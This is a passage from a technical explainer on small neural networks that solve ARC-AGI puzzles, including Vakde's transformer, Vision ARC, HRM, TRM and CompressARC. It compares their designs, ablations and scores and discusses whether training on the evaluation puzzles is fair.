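The network's vocabulary has only 14 tokens. Ten stand for colours. The other four mark the start of a sequence, the end of a row, the boundary between input and output, and the end of the sequence. The software writes each demonstration pair as one sequence. In the invented 3-by-3 puzzle, whose rule is to flip the grid left to right, the first pair takes 27 tokens if a slash marks the end of every row:

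```
start  2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 /  boundary  0 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 /  end
```

To answer a puzzle, the network receives everything up to the boundary and predicts the rest one token at a time. The row markers are part of the answer, so it also has to predict the output grid's size.

Attention by itself does not account for order, so the model also needs each token's position. Language models usually number tokens in a single line, which suits a sentence but obscures the shape of a grid. The cell directly below another comes 4 tokens later in a 3-by-3 grid and 31 tokens later in a 30-by-30 grid.

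Vakde gives each token three coordinates instead: a column, a row and a plane. The input grid lies on plane 1 and the output grid on plane 3, directly above it, with the three remaining markers on planes 0, 2 and 4. The network uses rotary position embedding, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are in each direction. The table shows the distance from an output cell to the input cell in the same place.

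| Size of both grids | Positions in a single line | Three-dimensional positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 13 tokens back | 2 planes down |
| 10 by 10 | 111 tokens back | 2 planes down |
| 30 by 30 | 931 tokens back | 2 planes down |

With three dimensions, a network that has learned to copy a cell in a small grid can also copy one in a large grid. The flip is a little harder because the distance to the source cell depends on the column. In each output row, the left cell comes from two columns to the right, the middle cell from the same column, and the right cell from two columns to the left.

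### How the network knows which rule to apply

When Vakde's network answers a puzzle, its input contains the test grid but none of the demonstration pairs. It must have stored the rule during training. Part of that storage is the task embedding, a list of numbers that belongs to one puzzle and that the software adds to every token in that puzzle's sequences. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights to reduce the loss:

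loss = −Σ log p(output token | input grid, earlier output tokens, task embedding)

The weights are the same for every puzzle, so they have to handle flips, fills, counts and every other operation the puzzles require. The embedding determines which of these the network applies. For the invented puzzle, training would have to find embedding values that make the network reverse each row.

A new puzzle has no embedding until the network has trained on it. Vakde therefore trains the network from random weights on the demonstration pairs of the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles together, hiding the answers to the evaluation puzzles' test inputs. The training data also includes related puzzles, including those in ConceptARC, which groups ARC-like puzzles by the concept they require.

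The first version had to predict the input grids as well as the outputs. Vakde reasoned that good prediction amounts to compression, and that compression uncovers general rules. For example, the instruction to repeat a zero a million times is much shorter than a million zeros, and the same instruction works for other characters. Vakde got the idea from solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by hand for three hours. After forming a hypothesis from the demonstrations, Vakde would correct it immediately on seeing the test input, and concluded that a network should learn from that input too.

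The improved version drops this feature. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that the network scores about 40% when it also trains on inputs and 44% when it doesn't. Predicting the inputs therefore isn't what makes this network work, though the theory may still be right about compression in general.

### Nearly three million versions of one puzzle

Augmentation makes extra training examples by changing every grid in a puzzle in the same way. A square has eight symmetries, counting the one that leaves it alone, and there are 9! ways to swap the nine colours other than black, which usually serves as the background:

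8 × 9! = 8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040

The invented puzzle has fewer distinct versions because it uses only three colours besides black. There are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to choose replacements for them, and applying the eight symmetries to each gives 4,032 versions. In practice a small sample is enough. Vakde's first network used 800 versions of each puzzle, and the improved one uses far fewer.

Augmentation can also change the rule. If we rotate the whole invented puzzle by 90 degrees, flipping left to right becomes flipping top to bottom. Vakde's first network used the same task embedding for both versions, so only the grid's appearance could indicate which way to flip it. The improved network adds an embedding for the symmetry. Vakde reports only a very mild gain from it, perhaps because most grids are distinctive enough to show their orientation.

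Recolouring causes a similar problem. Suppose a rule fills enclosed areas with yellow, and yellow never appears in the inputs. After recolouring, the fill might be pink in one version and green in another, and the input would not show which. The improved software avoids this by not changing colours that appear only in outputs.

Vakde wants to remove augmentation because it builds in a human judgment that rotating or recolouring a puzzle doesn't change its essential logic. A network that worked this out from the puzzles would have learned more by itself.

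### Choosing two answers

Augmentation also helps at the end, when the software has to choose its two attempts:

1. Make many versions of the test input.
2. Have the network produce an output for each one.
3. Undo the turn, reflection or recolouring in each output.
4. Submit the two grids that occur most often.

Here is one such version of the invented puzzle, turned clockwise. The network has to flip it top to bottom, and turning the result back gives the correct answer.

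```
Test input     Turned      Output      Turned back

0 2 1          0 3 0       1 0 1       1 2 0
3 0 0          0 0 2       0 0 2       0 0 3
0 0 1          1 0 1       0 3 0       1 0 0
```

Voting helps because correct answers are all the same grid, while mistakes tend to differ. A network can therefore solve a puzzle even if it gets most versions of it wrong. If it is right on only 240 of 800 versions, for example, the correct grid is still submitted unless two different wrong grids each get more votes.

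### The score and the ablations

Vakde's improved network solves 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Training and answering took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, which costs 67 cents to rent for that long. The first version had 28 million parameters, scored 27.5% and cost about $2. Vakde attributes most of the gain to newer transformer components, more varied data and doubling the number of layers from four to eight.

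Vakde also ran ablations, experiments that take away one part of a system to find out how much it contributes.

| Version of the network | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44% |
| No task embeddings | 24% |
| Positions in a single line | 24% |
| Each puzzle trained on separately | 20% |

Surprisingly, the network solves some puzzles without task embeddings, when it has only a test grid and no direct indication of the rule. This is probably because the grid identifies the puzzle. If the demonstrations all show a grey cross among blue dots, another grid with that pattern probably follows the same rule. The network still has to apply the rule to a grid it hasn't trained on, but it can find the rule by recognizing the puzzle's style. This would work poorly for the invented puzzle, because a few coloured cells on black could belong to many puzzles.

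The result for positions shows how much the network depends on what Vakde built in. The row markers contain enough information to reconstruct the grid, so a network with single-line positions could in principle learn that grids are two-dimensional, but with so little data it apparently doesn't learn this well enough. In Chollet's terms, the three-dimensional positions Vakde supplied are a prior.

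In the last ablation, the network starts again from random weights for each puzzle, as does CompressARC, a solver based on compression. It solves 20% of the puzzles this way, without experience of any other puzzle. The remaining 24 percentage points depend on training across puzzles, so learning one rule seems to help with others. But the ablation doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the training puzzles and how much from the other evaluation puzzles, which matters for whether the method is fair.

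Small differences between such scores mean little. Vakde combined the puzzles solved in several runs and got 55%, so different runs solve somewhat different puzzles. Variation between runs is too small to explain a drop of 20 points.

All of these scores are on public puzzles. The network starts from random weights, so it can't have memorized answers from the internet, but developers tend to keep the designs that do well on the puzzles they can check. HRM, a small network that refines its answers repeatedly, reportedly scored 40.3% on the public puzzles, while ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* measured 32% on the semi-private ones. Vakde's 44% might drop similarly on puzzles that no developer has seen.

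### Adapting to one puzzle at a time

Most other puzzle networks first learn from the public training puzzles, then use test-time training to adapt to each new puzzle, starting from the same weights every time. ARC Prize describes such methods as training the weights to represent a program that solves the task.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measure the amount of this training as follows:

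presentations = demonstration pairs × versions of the puzzle × repetitions

A standard setting for one of the tested networks uses 51 versions and 100 repetitions, which turns the invented puzzle's two pairs into 10,200 presentations. A person who solves the puzzle needs to look at each pair once or twice.

The ARC Tiny Transformer, from August 2026, shows how much adaptation can matter. According to N8Programs's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, the main version has 50 million parameters and a vocabulary of 19 tokens. It follows the design of Alibaba's language model Qwen3, but its vocabulary is too small to represent words.

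With its weights fixed and one attempt at the unaltered puzzle, the network solves 9% of the public evaluation puzzles. With test-time training, 128 augmented candidates and two attempts, it solves 47.75%. Combining the votes of three separately adapted copies raises this to 51.50%. Voting and the second attempt contribute to the improvement over 9%, as does test-time training. But the network clearly hadn't learned to infer most rules just by processing the examples.

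More first-stage training would probably not have closed the gap. Accuracy with fixed weights rose from 0.75% after 100 million tokens to 9% after 3 billion, then fell to 8.5% after 3.4 billion. A network almost nine times as large reached 9.25% after 800 million tokens. N8Programs also trained a separate network to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but it did not improve on simple voting.

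Networks trained on text also benefit from test-time training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reports up to six times the accuracy of a fine-tuned baseline, and 53.0% accuracy on the public puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter language model. So that model still needed to adapt to each puzzle, even though it had learned from text.

### Puzzles as pictures

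*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a 2026 paper by Hu, Cy and colleagues at MIT, treats the puzzles as images. Their system, Vision ARC, is based on the vision transformer, which divides a picture into small square patches and applies attention to them. It predicts the colour of every cell at once instead of writing its answer token by token, much as medical imaging software might label every pixel in a scan as tumour or healthy tissue.

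The software enlarges each grid by a random whole number and places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. A 3-by-3 grid can grow to 21 times its width and height, which turns each cell into a block of 441 pixels. This teaches the network that a rule normally stays the same when a picture gets bigger or moves. Each patch covers 2 by 2 pixels and can contain several colours, so patches vary far more than they would with one colour each, which makes memorizing harder.

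Hu and colleagues first train Vision ARC on the 400 public training puzzles, plus about 1,000 extra pairs per puzzle from RE-ARC, a set of programs that Michael Hodel wrote to generate more examples of the same rules. For each evaluation puzzle, they then give the network a new task embedding with random values and train it on that puzzle alone for about 70 seconds. Finally, the network predicts an output for each of 510 random views of the test input, and a vote among these predictions determines the answer.

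With 18 million parameters, Vision ARC solves 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8.3% of those in ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, the network gets 35.9% right from a single view. Voting across views raises this to 49.8%, and allowing a second attempt raises it to 54.5%. A larger version with 66 million parameters fits the training puzzles better but solves fewer new ones (53.0%).

Hu and colleagues then combined the vision transformer with a U-Net, an older type of network that processes images through small local filters. Together, the two networks reach 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2. In the study that Hu and colleagues use for comparison, people averaged 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1, without needing to train on 400,000 example pairs first as the models did.

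These results seem to contradict an earlier finding. Li et al. (2025), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, trained a plain vision transformer on one ARC puzzle at a time. It failed on most of them even with a million examples of each, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure. Li et al. blamed the way the network represented space. When they gave it one token per cell, better information about positions, and a way to mark which cells belong to the same object, it solved close to 100% of new examples on more than half of the 400 puzzles.

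The two papers ask different questions. Li et al. tested whether a network could learn a rule at all, given plenty of examples of it. Hu and colleagues point out that the improved network never solved a puzzle it hadn't trained on at length, whereas Vision ARC has to adapt to an unfamiliar rule from two to four pairs. But they agree about space. Hu and colleagues started with a plain version of their own network and added one feature at a time:

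| Feature added | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions | 32.8% |
| Relative two-dimensional positions | 43.0% |
| Larger canvas and 2-by-2 patches | 45.4% |
| Random placement | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement | 54.5% |

Half of the final score therefore comes from features that give the network prior knowledge about pictures. Two-dimensional positions matter less once the other features are present. Going back to single-line positions in the finished network lowers the score by only 3.5 points, compared with 20 in Vakde's. The canvas probably explains the difference. It is 32 patches wide whatever the size of the grid, so the patch directly below another is always 32 places later in the sequence. In Vakde's sequences, that distance changes from puzzle to puzzle.

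### Where Vision ARC's ability comes from

Hodel's programs are another human contribution. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained Vision ARC without them, using only the 1,302 demonstration pairs in the public training puzzles. Its best score was 40.0%, even with about 20 times the usual test-time training, which took around half an hour of computing per puzzle.

Without the first stage, the network still solved 35.5% of the puzzles. It began each puzzle with random weights and trained only on that puzzle's few example pairs and their augmented versions. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each setting once, so small differences are unreliable, but it is striking that a network could solve more than a third of the puzzles without training on any other puzzle or any text. Much of its success came from the design of the canvas and the augmentations.

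Language doesn't seem to add much to such a network. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) used language to guide Vision ARC's training, then removed the extra component before testing. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 49.75% to 50.62%, while accuracy with two attempts fell from 55.63% to 55.37%. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy with two attempts rose from 7.08% to 7.50%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs that Hu and colleagues report. Training a small network with some help from language is very different from pretraining a large one on the internet, so the result is weak evidence of what text does for language models.

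The task embedding also plays a different role in Vision ARC than in Vakde's network. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that after ordinary test-time training, a puzzle's embedding often stays close to its random starting values. Fixing it at random values, or at zero, hardly lowers the score. This makes sense because Vision ARC adapts all its weights to one puzzle. If the rule is to flip the grid, the weights can learn to flip every grid without an embedding that specifies the rule. Vakde's network uses the same weights for every puzzle, so it needs the embedding to distinguish one puzzle's rule from another's.

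Deliège and colleagues then froze the weights and trained only the embedding, whose 512 numbers make up less than 0.01% of the parameters. This solved 17% of the evaluation puzzles. For those puzzles, the network already contained the necessary operations, and training the embedding only selected the right combination.

To test whether such embeddings contain the rule, Deliège and colleagues made simple puzzles from four operations: moving a cell left, moving it up, and two ways of enlarging it. Using up to two operations at a time gives 15 rules. When they trained only the embedding, a simple classifier could identify the correct rule from it every time. When they used ordinary test-time training, the classifier was right 11.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance.

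In a second set of puzzles, a single cell moved by up to five places horizontally and vertically. The network could handle new rules that lay between those it had trained on, so it had learned something more useful than a list of separate rules. But unlike a person, it could not extend the pattern to rules outside that range.

### Higher scores and new puzzles

Vision ARC's successors have done better. *LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same layers repeatedly and reached 65.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 14.2% on ARC-AGI-2, again with 18 million parameters and RE-ARC data. A version with 3.8 million parameters scored 60.1% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as Hu and colleagues' two-network combination, which has 73 million.

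A test on new puzzles gave a less favourable result. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles covering 16 concepts for *ConceptARC at Scale* and checked them by hand. Each puzzle has three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. Vision ARC, trained from scratch on the new puzzles, answered 17.6% of the test inputs correctly. The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5%.

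Vision ARC's results varied widely by concept. It scored 38.5% on inside-outside puzzles and 37.1% on above-below puzzles, but 5.3% on counting and 0.1% on ordering. Counting and ordering were also difficult for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 33.3% and 40.3%. Part of the reason for this pattern could be that attention over a canvas suits relations between neighbouring regions better than comparisons among all the objects in a grid.

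The gap can't be attributed to language alone, because Qwen3.5-27B also has 1,500 times as many parameters as Vision ARC. Vision ARC may also have lacked the RE-ARC examples that helped it so much on the original puzzles. It still did better than three of the language models, including Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.5%, so learning from an enormous amount of text doesn't guarantee success on these puzzles.

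### Is it fair to learn from the evaluation puzzles?

Researchers argued on Twitter about Vakde's first version. Some called it "training on test", which is like seeing the exam answers in advance. Vakde replies that the phrase refers to training on the correct test outputs, which the network is never given. An evaluation puzzle's demonstration pairs are part of the question, and any solver, human or machine, has to learn from them.

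Critics also objected that the first version learned to predict the test inputs. Vakde considers this training legitimate because every solver receives the test input and ARC is meant to measure learning on the spot. The objection no longer affects the main result, since the improved version trains only on outputs and scores slightly higher.

Under the testing policy, the "test taker must not know what the test will be". Vakde takes "test taker" to mean the person who designs the system, who might otherwise build in solutions to particular puzzles, but thinks the wording should be clearer. This reading is reasonable, because if "test taker" meant the program, the policy would rule out test-time training, which the contest has long allowed.

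Vakde accepts one objection as valid, that the network trains on all 400 evaluation puzzles together, whereas test-time training traditionally handles one at a time. A system in ordinary use can't wait for 400 problems to arrive before it starts on the first. Training on the puzzles together also lets the network use the demonstrations in one to learn an operation it needs in another. With about three demonstration pairs per puzzle, the evaluation set adds about 1,200 pairs, almost as many as the public training puzzles contain. Chollet's formula counts these pairs as experience, even without the test answers.

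How much this helps depends on the network. Hu and colleagues compared the two ways of doing test-time training in Vision ARC:

| | All evaluation puzzles together | One puzzle at a time |
|---|---|---|
| After training on other puzzles | 44.8% | 54.5% |
| Starting from random weights | 29.1% | 26.4% |

Training on all the puzzles together helped a little when the network had no earlier training, and hurt when it did. Hu and colleagues suspect that long training on the evaluation puzzles makes the network forget what it learned before. But TRM, a 7-million-parameter network that refines its answers repeatedly, scored 44.6% when it trained on the evaluation puzzles together with the rest, and at most 37.5% when Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained it on other puzzles first and then on each evaluation puzzle separately. They also varied the amount of training, so the two figures aren't perfectly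 comparable.

The decisive experiment for Vakde's network would be to train it on the public training puzzles, then adapt a fresh copy to each evaluation puzzle separately. The 20% ablation doesn't do this, because it also removes the training puzzles. Until someone runs that experiment, the fairest comparison for the 44% is TRM's 44.6%, which also came from training on all the evaluation puzzles at once. Vision ARC scored 54.5% on a harder version of the test, but it had far more examples to train on.

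## Solvers built on repeated refinement and on compression

Vakde's transformer writes each cell of its answer once and can't revise it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which gets almost the same score, drafts a whole grid and then passes the draft through the same small network many times. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and, like TRM, doesn't train on any text. It learns nothing from other puzzles and looks for the shortest description of the one it has to solve.

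### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, released in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters, and its design draws on the idea that the brain processes information at several speeds. One module updates a set of numbers frequently, and a second module updates another set less often. After six updates, HRM produces an output grid and a score that determines whether to stop. If it continues, the next round starts from the numbers the last one produced, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

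In ARC Prize's tests, HRM scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2 but 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which was impressive for such a small network. To find the source of that ability, ARC Prize changed one part of the system at a time. The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little, since replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the transformer.

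The rounds mattered much more. Allowing two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the rounds in training, apparently because learning to correct its answers improved the network's first attempt. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a network limited to one round in both training and answering.

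HRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles together with 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the 560 others, the score on the public puzzles fell from 41% to 31%. Vakde's network lost a similar amount in the same kind of test. ARC Prize concluded that learning across puzzles has limited impact, and that HRM mostly learns each rule from the puzzle's own demonstrations. But the evaluation puzzles could still help one another in ARC Prize's experiment. ARC Prize guessed, but didn't test, that training on each one separately would give about 21%. If that is right, about half of HRM's score depends on learning across puzzles, which is more than a limited impact.

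### The Tiny Recursive Model as an algorithm

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single network, TRM, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM works with the puzzle input *x* (including a task embedding), the current answer *y*, and a hidden state *z* that holds intermediate results. All three are lists of numbers, and a final step converts *y* into colours.

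```
repeat for up to 16 rounds:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z ← net(x + y + z)
        y ← net(y + z)
    in training: compare y with the correct output
                 and adjust the weights
```

The same network makes both updates. It revises the hidden state *z* when its input includes *x*, and the answer when *x* is left out. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares *z* to a chain of thought, because without it the network would have no record of how it reached its current answer. Unlike a language model's chain of thought, *z* contains no words, and nobody can read it directly.

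Reusing the layers makes a shallow network behave like a very deep one. Its effective depth is the number of layers that the information passes through from start to finish:

```
HRM    4 layers × 3 calls × 2 cycles × 16 rounds  =  384
TRM    2 layers × 7 calls × 3 cycles × 16 rounds  =  672
```

Training an ordinary network with 672 layers would require a lot of memory, because gradient descent has to trace the error back through every layer. TRM traces the error back through only the last of the three cycles in each round. HRM had traced it through only two calls, relying on a theorem that applies once the numbers have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they were still changing. On a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles, tracing the error through the full cycle raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

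In other Sudoku experiments, merging *y* and *z* into a single state lowered accuracy to 71.9%, and splitting *z* into several states lowered it to 77.6%. Doubling the number of layers while halving the number of updates to *z* gave 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorize the training puzzles when there are so few of them, but has no theory of why recursion helps.

With two attempts per puzzle, TRM solves 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A 27-million-parameter network that predicted the output without refinement scored 21.0% and 0%.

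### How much TRM depends on voting and puzzle labels

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether TRM repeatedly checks and corrects its work, as a person might, using the trained copy that ARC Prize had published to verify TRM's score. This copy solved 38.25% of the puzzles after the first recursion step and 40.5% after later steps. Running it for longer than in training added nothing. When it answers, then, TRM behaves much like an ordinary network that makes a few small corrections.

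Voting contributed more. Like Vakde's software, TRM chooses its answer by a vote over altered versions of the test input. With 1,000 versions, it got 40% of the puzzles right on its first attempt, compared with 29.25% from a single pass over the unaltered puzzle. Voting therefore accounted for 43 of the 160 puzzles it solved.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also gave TRM the wrong task embedding for each puzzle, and its score fell to zero. TRM, like Vakde's network, relies on the embedding to indicate the rule, so this result is weaker evidence against TRM than it might seem. Vakde's network could solve some puzzles without task embeddings, but it had also been trained without them.

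The more serious limitation is that TRM has no embedding for a puzzle it hasn't trained on, so it can't attempt one without further training. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) did this training within the contest's computing limits, starting from a TRM that had scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. After training on the demonstrations of unseen semi-private puzzles, the model solved 6.67% of them. Adjusting all the weights worked better than training only the new embeddings, which suggests that the network didn't already contain every operation the new puzzles required.

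### Successors and the limits of comparing them

Two later networks simplify the recursion further. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use one state *s* and one rule for updating it. Leaving out a step that keeps the numbers in a normal range, the rule is:

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × net(s + x)

The rate *a* differs across the 512 numbers that describe each cell. Where *a* is 1, the network's latest output replaces the old value. Where it is 1/13, the slowest rate in the ARC version, 12/13 of the old value remains after each update. The software reads the answer only from the slower half of these numbers, so an intermediate result must last several updates to affect the answer much. The averaging seems to prevent memorization. Without it, the Sudoku version solved 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones, while the full design solved 91% of new ones.

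*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a model of the same name, URM, that is closer to an ordinary transformer. It applies the same four layers eight times in each of up to 16 rounds. A plain version of this looped transformer solved 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on the first attempt. Tracing errors back through only the later loops raised this to 45.3%. Adding a short convolution, which mixes information from neighbouring positions in the sequence, raised it to 53.8%. Neighbouring positions usually hold neighbouring cells in a row, so the convolution may work partly as a hint about the shape of a grid.

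| Network | Attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 40.3% | 5.0% | Two networks of 4 |
| TRM | 2 | 44.6% | 7.8% | 2 |
| Simpler TRM | 2 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 2 |
| URM | 1 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 4 |

URM seems to perform clearly best, even with only one attempt, but Glass and colleagues point out that it has twice as many layers as their network and trained for twice as many epochs, or passes through the data. Longer training can raise scores considerably. According to the model page *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, a TRM reached about 15% on ARC-AGI-2 after twice the usual number of epochs, with extra examples from RE-ARC. That is almost URM's score, so URM's advantage on these puzzles may have little to do with its design.

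The simpler network is a better match for TRM because it has the same number of layers and trained for the same number of epochs. But Glass and colleagues compared it with TRM's published ARC scores and didn't retrain TRM with their own settings. Differences in training can affect scores. In a separate test on mazes, they corrected an error in how TRM's software made extra training examples, and TRM's accuracy rose from the published 85.3% to 94.5%. The simpler network's half-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 also amounts to less than one puzzle out of 120.

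URM's score also depends heavily on how it chooses between answers. When it generated 1,000 answers per puzzle, at least one was correct for 85.1% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. So it could generate the right answer but didn't rank it first for nearly a third of the puzzles.

### Vakde's objection to recursion

Vakde thinks researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from these networks. One complaint is that "7 million parameters" doesn't count TRM's task embeddings. Each version of each puzzle has its own embedding of 512 numbers. With ConceptARC included, TRM trains on 960 puzzles and makes about 1,000 versions of each:

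960 puzzles × 1,000 versions × 512 numbers ≈ 490 million

The true total is probably lower, because some puzzles have fewer distinct versions. Vakde estimates more than 300 million in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*. Either way, the network itself makes up only about 2% of the numbers that training adjusts.

Vakde argues that so many embeddings encourage memorization, because each could store what to do with particular grids instead of a general rule. This is plausible, since each version of a puzzle has its own embedding, shared only by its two or three demonstration pairs. Vakde's own network uses a single embedding for all versions of a puzzle, which makes memorizing any one version less useful.

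Still, the embeddings can't contain the test answers, because TRM never receives those in training. To apply a rule to a puzzle, TRM uses its 7 million weights and one embedding of 512 numbers. The other embeddings take up storage but play no direct part in that answer, so Vakde's suggestion of calling the 7 million weights "active" is fair. But TRM had to learn all the embeddings as well as those weights to be able to apply every rule.

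Vakde also objects that recursion may be unnecessary. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that an ordinary eight-layer transformer gets the same score as TRM and is far cheaper to train. The transformer trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, while TRM took about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or about 288 chip-hours. In Vakde's view, the only confirmed benefit of recursion is that it allows more computation without moving more data in and out of memory.

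The best evidence against this comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared looped and ordinary transformers with equal amounts of computation. An ordinary transformer with 32 different layers solved 23.75% of the puzzles on its first attempt, while a looped one that used the same four layers eight times solved 40% with an eighth of the parameters.

But Gao and colleagues' ordinary transformers were surprisingly weak. Those with eight layers solved between 7% and 11% of the puzzles, and no more than 17.4% with ten attempts, while Vakde's eight-layer network solved 44% with two attempts. Something other than depth must explain the difference. One possible explanation is Vakde's use of three-dimensional positions, since the network's score fell by 20 points without them. Gao and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that looping helps in their system, but an ordinary transformer can do much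 better than theirs did.

Vakde's network also relies on some repetition. It writes one token at a time, so a 10-by-10 answer takes 111 passes through its eight layers. Earlier cells can therefore guide later ones, but the network can't correct a mistake once it has written it.

Recursion seems more useful for other puzzles. Glass and colleagues' Sudoku network solved 85.1% of new puzzles after 8 rounds and 96.7% after 64, although it had trained with at most 16. *Depth vs Recursion*, a study of networks that reassemble jigsaw puzzles, found that TRM and an ordinary transformer did about equally well on grids up to 3 by 3, but that the ordinary transformer's performance collapsed on harder ones. In a Sudoku, each number the solver fills in rules out others, so a solution may require a long chain of deductions. Many ARC puzzles probably need fewer steps once the solver has found the rule,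 which would explain why TRM got most of its ARC score from the first step.

Recursion is one way to get a small network to about 45% on ARC, and Vakde's network reaches about the same score without it. We don't know whether recursion helps beyond that, because nobody has added loops to Vakde's network while keeping everything else the same.

### Description length

All these networks learn from hundreds of puzzles, whereas CompressARC learns from one at a time. It relies on the idea that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data.

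The description length of some data is the number of bits in the shortest message from which a receiver could reconstruct it exactly. The sender and receiver agree on a language beforehand. A message that uses a rule has two parts:

description length = bits to state the rule + bits to correct what the rule gets wrong

The simplest message has no rule and lists every cell. Specifying one of ten colours takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so nine cells take about 30 bits. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a solver that searches for short programs, uses the same calculation and adds a few bits for the height and width of the grid.

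In the invented 3-by-3 puzzle from earlier, flipping the grid left to right gives the right output for both demonstration pairs, while a quarter-turn clockwise gives it only for the first. Suppose the receiver already has the input grids and the language has 256 possible instructions, so naming one takes 8 bits.

| Description of the two outputs | Rule | Corrections or listed cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
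| List every cell | 0 bits | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Turn clockwise, then correct the second output | 8 bits | 28 bits | 36 bits |
| Flip left to right | 8 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits |

The turn gets six cells wrong in the second output. Marking each of the nine cells as right or wrong takes 9 bits, and choosing among the nine other colours takes 3.17 bits per wrong cell, or 19 bits for all six. The flip needs no corrections, so it gives the shortest description. It also produces the test output with no extra bits, whereas the message that lists cells doesn't specify that output.

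The result depends on the language. If one of the 256 instructions meant "print these two output grids", it would also take 8 bits but would be useless for the test. A preference for short descriptions therefore finds sensible rules only if someone has chosen a language in which those rules are short.

### How CompressARC solves a puzzle

Since searching for the shortest program directly isn't feasible, Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, approximate the search with a neural network that gradient descent can improve gradually. It turns a collection of random numbers, *z*, into a complete puzzle, including the inputs, the outputs and the missing test output. (This *z* has a different role from the one in TRM.) Leaving out how much weight each part receives, the loss is:

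loss = KL(distribution of z ‖ random noise) − log p(known grids | z)

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how many bits it takes to make *z* differ from pure noise. Pure noise takes no bits, because the receiver can generate it without any message. The second part measures how many bits it takes to correct the known grids wherever the network's predictions are wrong. The test output has no correct version to compare with, so it doesn't affect the loss. The network fills it in according to whatever pattern best compresses the rest.

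CompressARC starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. With two attempts per puzzle, it solves 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, an image-processing network, on the demonstration pairs of one puzzle at a time, and it solved 0.75%. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC scores about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

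In one puzzle that CompressARC solves, light blue lines divide the grid into nine boxes. The corner boxes stay black, the middle one becomes magenta, and each of the other four gets a colour that depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the lines into its answer. By 200, it was filling areas with solid colour and stopping at the lines. By 350, it had matched the right colours to the four sides, and it later got the middle right too.

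Liao and Gu could also see what the finished network had stored in *z*. Of 18 blocks of numbers, 14 contained no information. The others included the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, much the same facts a person would use to explain the solution. But the result was partly luck, because in some repeats of the experiment the network lost one of these blocks during training and then usually failed to find the answer.

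The method doesn't strictly minimize description length, because training adjusts all 76,000 weights for each puzzle but the loss leaves out the bits needed to store them. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, while listing a full 30-by-30 grid takes only about 3,000. Liao and Gu argue that the weights can be ignored because the parts they do count make up most of the program's length, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

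The network's design is probably what stops it from memorizing the puzzle in its weights, which it could otherwise do without adding to the loss. The network treats all colours except black in the same way, so the weights alone can't make one box red and another green. Such information has to come from *z*, where it adds to the loss.

### What people built into CompressARC

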